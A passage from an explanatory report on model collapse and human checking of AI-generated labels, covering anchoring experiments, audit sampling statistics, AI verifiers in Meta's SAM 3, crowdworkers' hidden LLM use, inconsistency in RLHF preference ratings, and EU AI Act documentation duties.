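Public evidence suggests that language-model pretraining is far from a closed loop. Datasets have grown between generations, from 1.4 trillion word fragments for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and developers have little reason to delete good human text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes keeping human data in the mix as the standard remedy for model collapse. The major developers are therefore unlikely to see error grow without limit over the generations.

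The weaker kind of collapse, in which generated data limits further improvement, is harder to rule out. Its conditions are a lasting share of generated data, errors that don't cancel out, and a very large dataset. Web-scale pretraining could meet all three. Developers also can't always tell which data is real. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that machine-written material has entered web text, benchmarks and even annotations that crowdworkers were supposed to write themselves.

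Training after pretraining comes closer to a loop. DeepSeek-V4 learns partly from scores that it gives its own answers, and many models learn from responses or judgements by other models. Automatic tests, new user prompts and some human labels still bring in outside information. The risk of collapse is greatest for open-ended tasks, where tests can't check the answers and a developer might use the same few judges for several generations of models.

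Outsiders can't measure how much harm this does, because the leading laboratories don't publish their data mixtures in enough detail. A developer could measure it by training two models, one with the generated data and one without, and comparing them on real data as both datasets grow. The developer should report results on rare cases separately, because a model can get worse at them while its average score still looks good.

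## What human checking still catches

Only people can stop errors from building up in tasks that no program can check, but they rarely label items from scratch once a model has taken over the labelling. Instead, they write the model's instructions, correct the labels it suggests, and audit samples of its finished work.

Instructions matter more when a model does the labelling, because it applies a badly worded rule to every item. People who correct or audit the model's work often see its answer first and may accept it too easily.

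### Correcting suggestions

A checker can under-correct, by accepting a wrong suggestion, or over-correct, by rejecting a right one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both in an experiment with 2,784 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and decided whether the figure was right. The suggestions were labelled as AI-generated, but the researchers had written them to control the mistakes.

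The experiment varied three things at random. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The results cover the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

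People who had to supply the right figure accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as one would expect if people avoid extra work, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. The extra work changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

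In most real projects, far fewer than four in seven suggestions are wrong, so over-correction does more harm. Suppose 500 of a machine's 10,000 labels are wrong. Checkers who catch 70% of the mistakes fix 350 labels. If they also change 5% of the 9,500 right labels, they add 475 mistakes, and the dataset ends up with 125 more mistakes than it had before. Making corrections more laborious might prevent some of this damage, but it would also leave more of the machine's mistakes in place. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the errors left after people check suggestions are more systematic than the errors people make alone, and a trained model reproduces systematic errors more readily.

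One proposal is to have one group judge the suggested labels and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a label creates no extra work for the person who does it. Meta organised the human work on *SAM 3* similarly. Each verifier did only one type of check, and incomplete sets of masks went to a separate correction step.

Participants with more favourable views of AI and automation also accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This finding is based on the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey of their attitudes a week before the task. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between participants may explain the result. But if the result holds, AI developers may be a poor choice for checking AI labels, because they probably like the technology more than most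 people do.

The bonus had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small or because participants were already doing their best. The accuracy of the first three suggestions had no clear effect either. The kind of mistake mattered much more. People caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of mistakes that broke the task's definitions. On one table the suggestion was right, but confirming it took specialist knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

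These checkers were therefore good at finding slips but bad at finding misunderstandings, which a real model would probably repeat throughout a dataset. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have understood the definitions better on their own.

### How suggestions change the labels

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured it by comparing annotators who saw a language model's labels with annotators who didn't. The 410 annotators labelled quotes from community conversations, most of them about health and vaccine decisions in New York during the pandemic. Five people read each quote and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. A theme counted if at least three of the five chose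 it.

Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose 81–87% of those themes, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. By one measure, the suggestions influenced annotators most when the screen highlighted GPT-4's themes in advance. All five annotators then agreed on 38% of those themes, up from 8% without suggestions.

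The task is subjective, so some of the change in people's labels could be improvement, if GPT-4 drew attention to themes they had overlooked. Annotators who saw its suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others. Whether or not their labels improved, they were no longer an independent test of GPT-4. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses themes or wrongly adds them, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels made with its help. A developer who used the assisted labels as a test set would report a much higher score for the same model.

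The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the quotes. Unaided annotators found only four in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, which made this the rarest personal motive. Annotators with GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which put it level with the second most common motive.

The suggestions did not save time either. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66–79 seconds with them, although the longer times include answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports the opposite from a much smaller test, in which two people checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, they took about 50% longer and agreed slightly less. Whether checking is faster than labelling probably depends on how quickly a person can see that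 a suggestion is wrong.

Some designs try to limit anchoring. In DeepMind's fact-checking tests, described earlier, showing new raters evidence without a verdict helped them without making them accept more of the AI's mistakes. Yi gives the checker two conflicting transcriptions instead of one suggestion and argues that this reduces anchoring, but did not test the claim. A second check is also useful when nobody is anchored. In the same project, one checker accidentally left every field of an entry blank, and comparing the entry with the other checker's version exposed the gap.

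### What a clean audit proves

An audit has people check a random sample of the finished labels. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 machine labels and an audit of 300 finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 – p)^300.

Suppose people check 300 labels drawn at random from a set of 100,000 and find no errors. If 1% of the labels in the set were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be about 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the labels are wrong, though that could still be 1,000 labels.

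If people audit n items and find no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 items without a mistake. If they find one mistake in the audit of 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and if they find two, to about 2.1%.

The calculation assumes that auditors notice every mistake. If they notice only a share d, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). The participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught 31% of the mistakes that broke the definitions. Auditors who did no better could find nothing wrong in 300 items even though about 3,200 of the 100,000 labels contained such mistakes. It is therefore better for auditors to label the sample without seeing the machine's answers, then compare the two sets of labels. Even if this takes 50% longer, it adds little time for a few hundred items. Labelling this way won't help if the auditors misunderstand the definitions,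 so difficult categories need experts.

Random audits also provide little information about small groups. A group that makes up 0.2% of the dataset has 200 items, and a sample of 300 will contain 0.6 of them on average. There is a 55% chance (0.998^300) that the sample will contain none, so the audit would probably miss the errors even if the machine had mislabelled the whole group.

The usual solution is to sample each group separately. If auditors check 59 items from the small group and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the group's labels are wrong. To estimate the error rate for the whole dataset, they have to weight each group's error rate by its size. Suppose the small group makes up 0.2% of the dataset, and auditors find 30 mistakes in 60 of its items and none in 240 items from the rest. Pooling the samples would give an error rate of 10% (30/300), but the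 weighted estimate is 0.1% (0.2% × 50%).

Auditors can sample a particular group of items only if somebody knows which items belong to it. A company can sample complaints by language or product because it records both, but it probably has no record of which complaints are sarcastic. Auditors can look for unknown problems by checking labels the machine was confident about, since people would otherwise review only the items below the confidence threshold.

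This check should include a random sample of the high-confidence labels, to estimate how many are wrong. Auditors can also search for warning signs, such as nearly identical items with different labels or items that a second model labels differently. This search should find more mistakes per hour, but it can't measure the error rate, because the items it selects aren't typical. Reading the mistakes also helps, because finding one sarcastic complaint labelled as an enquiry can prompt auditors to search for others.

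### When the checkers are models

For SAM 3, Meta handed much of the checking to two AI verifiers, one for mask quality and one for missing objects. People correct the images that fail the check for missing objects.

Meta tested the verifiers on items that several people had already judged. It set aside one person's answer and treated the majority answer of the others as correct. By this standard, the mask-quality verifier was right 77.7% of the time and a single person 75%. On missing objects, the verifier was right 81.1% of the time and a person 81.8%. Each question had five or six possible answers, so some disagreements may be about why a mask was bad rather than whether to reject it. Like the annotator tests described earlier, this test counts a mistake as correct if most people make it.

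The table shows how long people spent on each image-phrase pair. The images were of food and drink, a subject Meta had not trained SAM 3 or the verifiers on for this test. The average reflects the training data, where the phrase describes an object that is not in the image in 88.5% of pairs.

| Method | Object present | Object absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw every mask | 236 s | 71 s | 90 s |
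| People start from proposed masks | 205 s | 70 s | 86 s |
| People verify, then correct | 207 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| AI verifies, people correct | 152 s | 6 s | 23 s |

Giving people proposed masks alone saved almost no time. Splitting the work into separate checks saved 36 seconds per pair, and adding AI verifiers saved another 27 seconds. About three-quarters of the verifiers' saving came from confirming that an object wasn't there. When the object was present, people still spent two and a half minutes on each pair.

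Human and AI verifiers are similarly accurate, so Meta infers that they produce labels of similar quality. Meta got more direct evidence by training a model on food images with three sets of labels: unchecked machine proposals, proposals filtered by the AI verifiers, and proposals that people had checked and corrected. The unchecked labels gave the worst results. The AI-filtered labels eventually did about as well as the human-corrected ones, provided the training data also included the general dataset that people had helped to label. Without that dataset, the gap between the two was larger, mainly because the AI verifiers could reject bad masks but nobody had added the missing ones.

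In the full system, people see only the items that the verifiers reject. If a verifier makes the same mistake as the model that proposed the mask, as related models often do, the mistake enters the dataset without human review. Any human audit of such a system should therefore include accepted items.

### Human labels that people didn't make

An audit is also less useful if the auditors secretly use a language model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers it studied had used one when paid to summarise texts. The estimate was based on the workers' keystrokes and a classifier that detects machine-written text. Workers had a financial reason to use a model, since they could finish more tasks in the same time.

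The estimate comes from one summarising task on one platform, soon after ChatGPT's release, and language models are unusually well suited to summarising. It doesn't show how common the practice is now, or how often people use a model to choose between fixed categories. Models have become much better at such work since, so people are probably more tempted to use them.

When workers copy validation labels from a machine, the machine being tested looks more accurate than it is. Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of items and the error tolerance is 5%. If the validation labels are correct, the model fails. But if workers took a random 40% of those labels from the same model, the model will disagree with the validation set on only 4.8% of items (0.6 × 8%) and pass. Copying from a different model would have a smaller effect, depending on how many mistakes the two models share.

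*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) examined ways to stop workers from using language models. For written answers, a platform can block pasting or record keystrokes, though a determined worker can retype text from another screen. A multiple-choice label takes only a click, which gives no sign of where the answer came from. One possible test is to include items on which people nearly always agree and models are usually wrong. Judgements about loneliness came close to this in the annotation tests described earlier. A worker who keeps giving the model's answer on such items is probably copying it, or at least no longer providing the independent judgement the buyer is paying for.

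### What else people notice

Human checkers are valuable partly because their mistakes differ from a model's. That difference shrinks when people anchor on a machine's label, use AI verifiers or secretly copy a model's answers, so a human label and a machine label may agree because one influenced the other. A project can preserve some independence by having people label a random sample before they see any machine output.

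People also notice when the instructions don't work. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and the unaided annotators disagreed so much about which quotes concerned health education and support from community organisations that the F1 score for that theme was only 0.20. This suggests that GPT-4 understood the category differently from people. When annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions, the score rose to 0.76. A researcher who saw only the 0.76 would have had no reason to recheck the definition.

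People labelling data for SAM 3 could reject a phrase as impossible to outline, such as "it" or "blue", or say they were still unsure after looking it up. Meta trained another model to filter out phrases like these. Such a filter learns from problems that people have already identified, so when the instructions or the data change, somebody may need to label a new batch by hand to find new problems, with "can't tell" as a permitted answer.

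### Are human labels a firm enough standard?

The case for human checking assumes that human judgement is worth preserving. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many preference labels used in training don't express preferences. They draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

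In two datasets, people rated AI responses or the harmfulness of requests on a scale of about 100 points. In the first, the same person's ratings of nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second dataset, ratings of requests with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

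These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. The less consistent raters rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rated every request 100 would be perfectly consistent and extremely strict, which may explain part of the link. The researchers say nobody has shown whether removing inconsistent raters improves the reward model.

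*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different assumption, that each comparison has a true preference behind the noisy votes. Its method estimates how reliable each annotator is and which response is truly better, using each estimate to improve the other until both stabilise. Pairs on which reliable annotators agree then count for more in training. With five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets more weight than a 3–2 vote, whereas ordinary training treats them the same. The difference is limited, though, because the published formula gives every pair at least half the maximum weight.

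If a hidden true preference exists, this is a sensible way to find it. But it can make an annotator with unusual taste look unreliable, and annotators who all accept the same machine suggestion look very reliable. A better way of combining votes also can't produce a preference where people have none, as with the greeting.

The weakness of human labels doesn't justify trusting machine labels instead. A model that always rates the greeting at 70 is more consistent than the person who gave it 10, 50 and 100, but that consistency isn't evidence that 70 reflects anyone's preference. Developers also usually judge AI raters by their agreement with people, so they need to know how stable the human answers are. The objection to human labels is also much weaker for questions with definite answers, such as whether a figure in a table is right.

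Developers can partly measure how unreliable auditors are by giving them some items twice. Suppose an auditor choosing between two responses repeats the original choice on 80% of pairs. If the changes are random slips, the auditor slips on about 11% of pairs, because two answers will then match about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). Even a perfect machine would appear to be wrong on about 11% of that auditor's labels. Repeats don't show whether auditors interpret the instructions differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both will be consistent, but they will keep disagreeing until somebody clarifies the instructions.

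### Recording who judged what

Many of these problems are much easier to correct if the dataset records where each label came from. A useful record would show whether a person or a model produced the label, which versions of the model and instructions were used, and whether a checker saw a suggested label first. It would also keep any individual votes and the original label after a correction. If an audit finds that one model mislabelled sarcastic complaints, the developer can find every label from that model and have people review them. With only the final answers, the developer may have to check the whole dataset again. The HiFi-UMI project already records the source and review status of each annotation.

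The European Union's AI Act requires some documentation of this kind. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, must describe where the training data came from and how it was selected and labelled. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most such systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

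Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for it covers AI-generated data and the models that produced it. For models released before that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act requires descriptions of datasets and procedures but not a history of each label, so a developer could comply and still be unable to tell which labels a person had checked.
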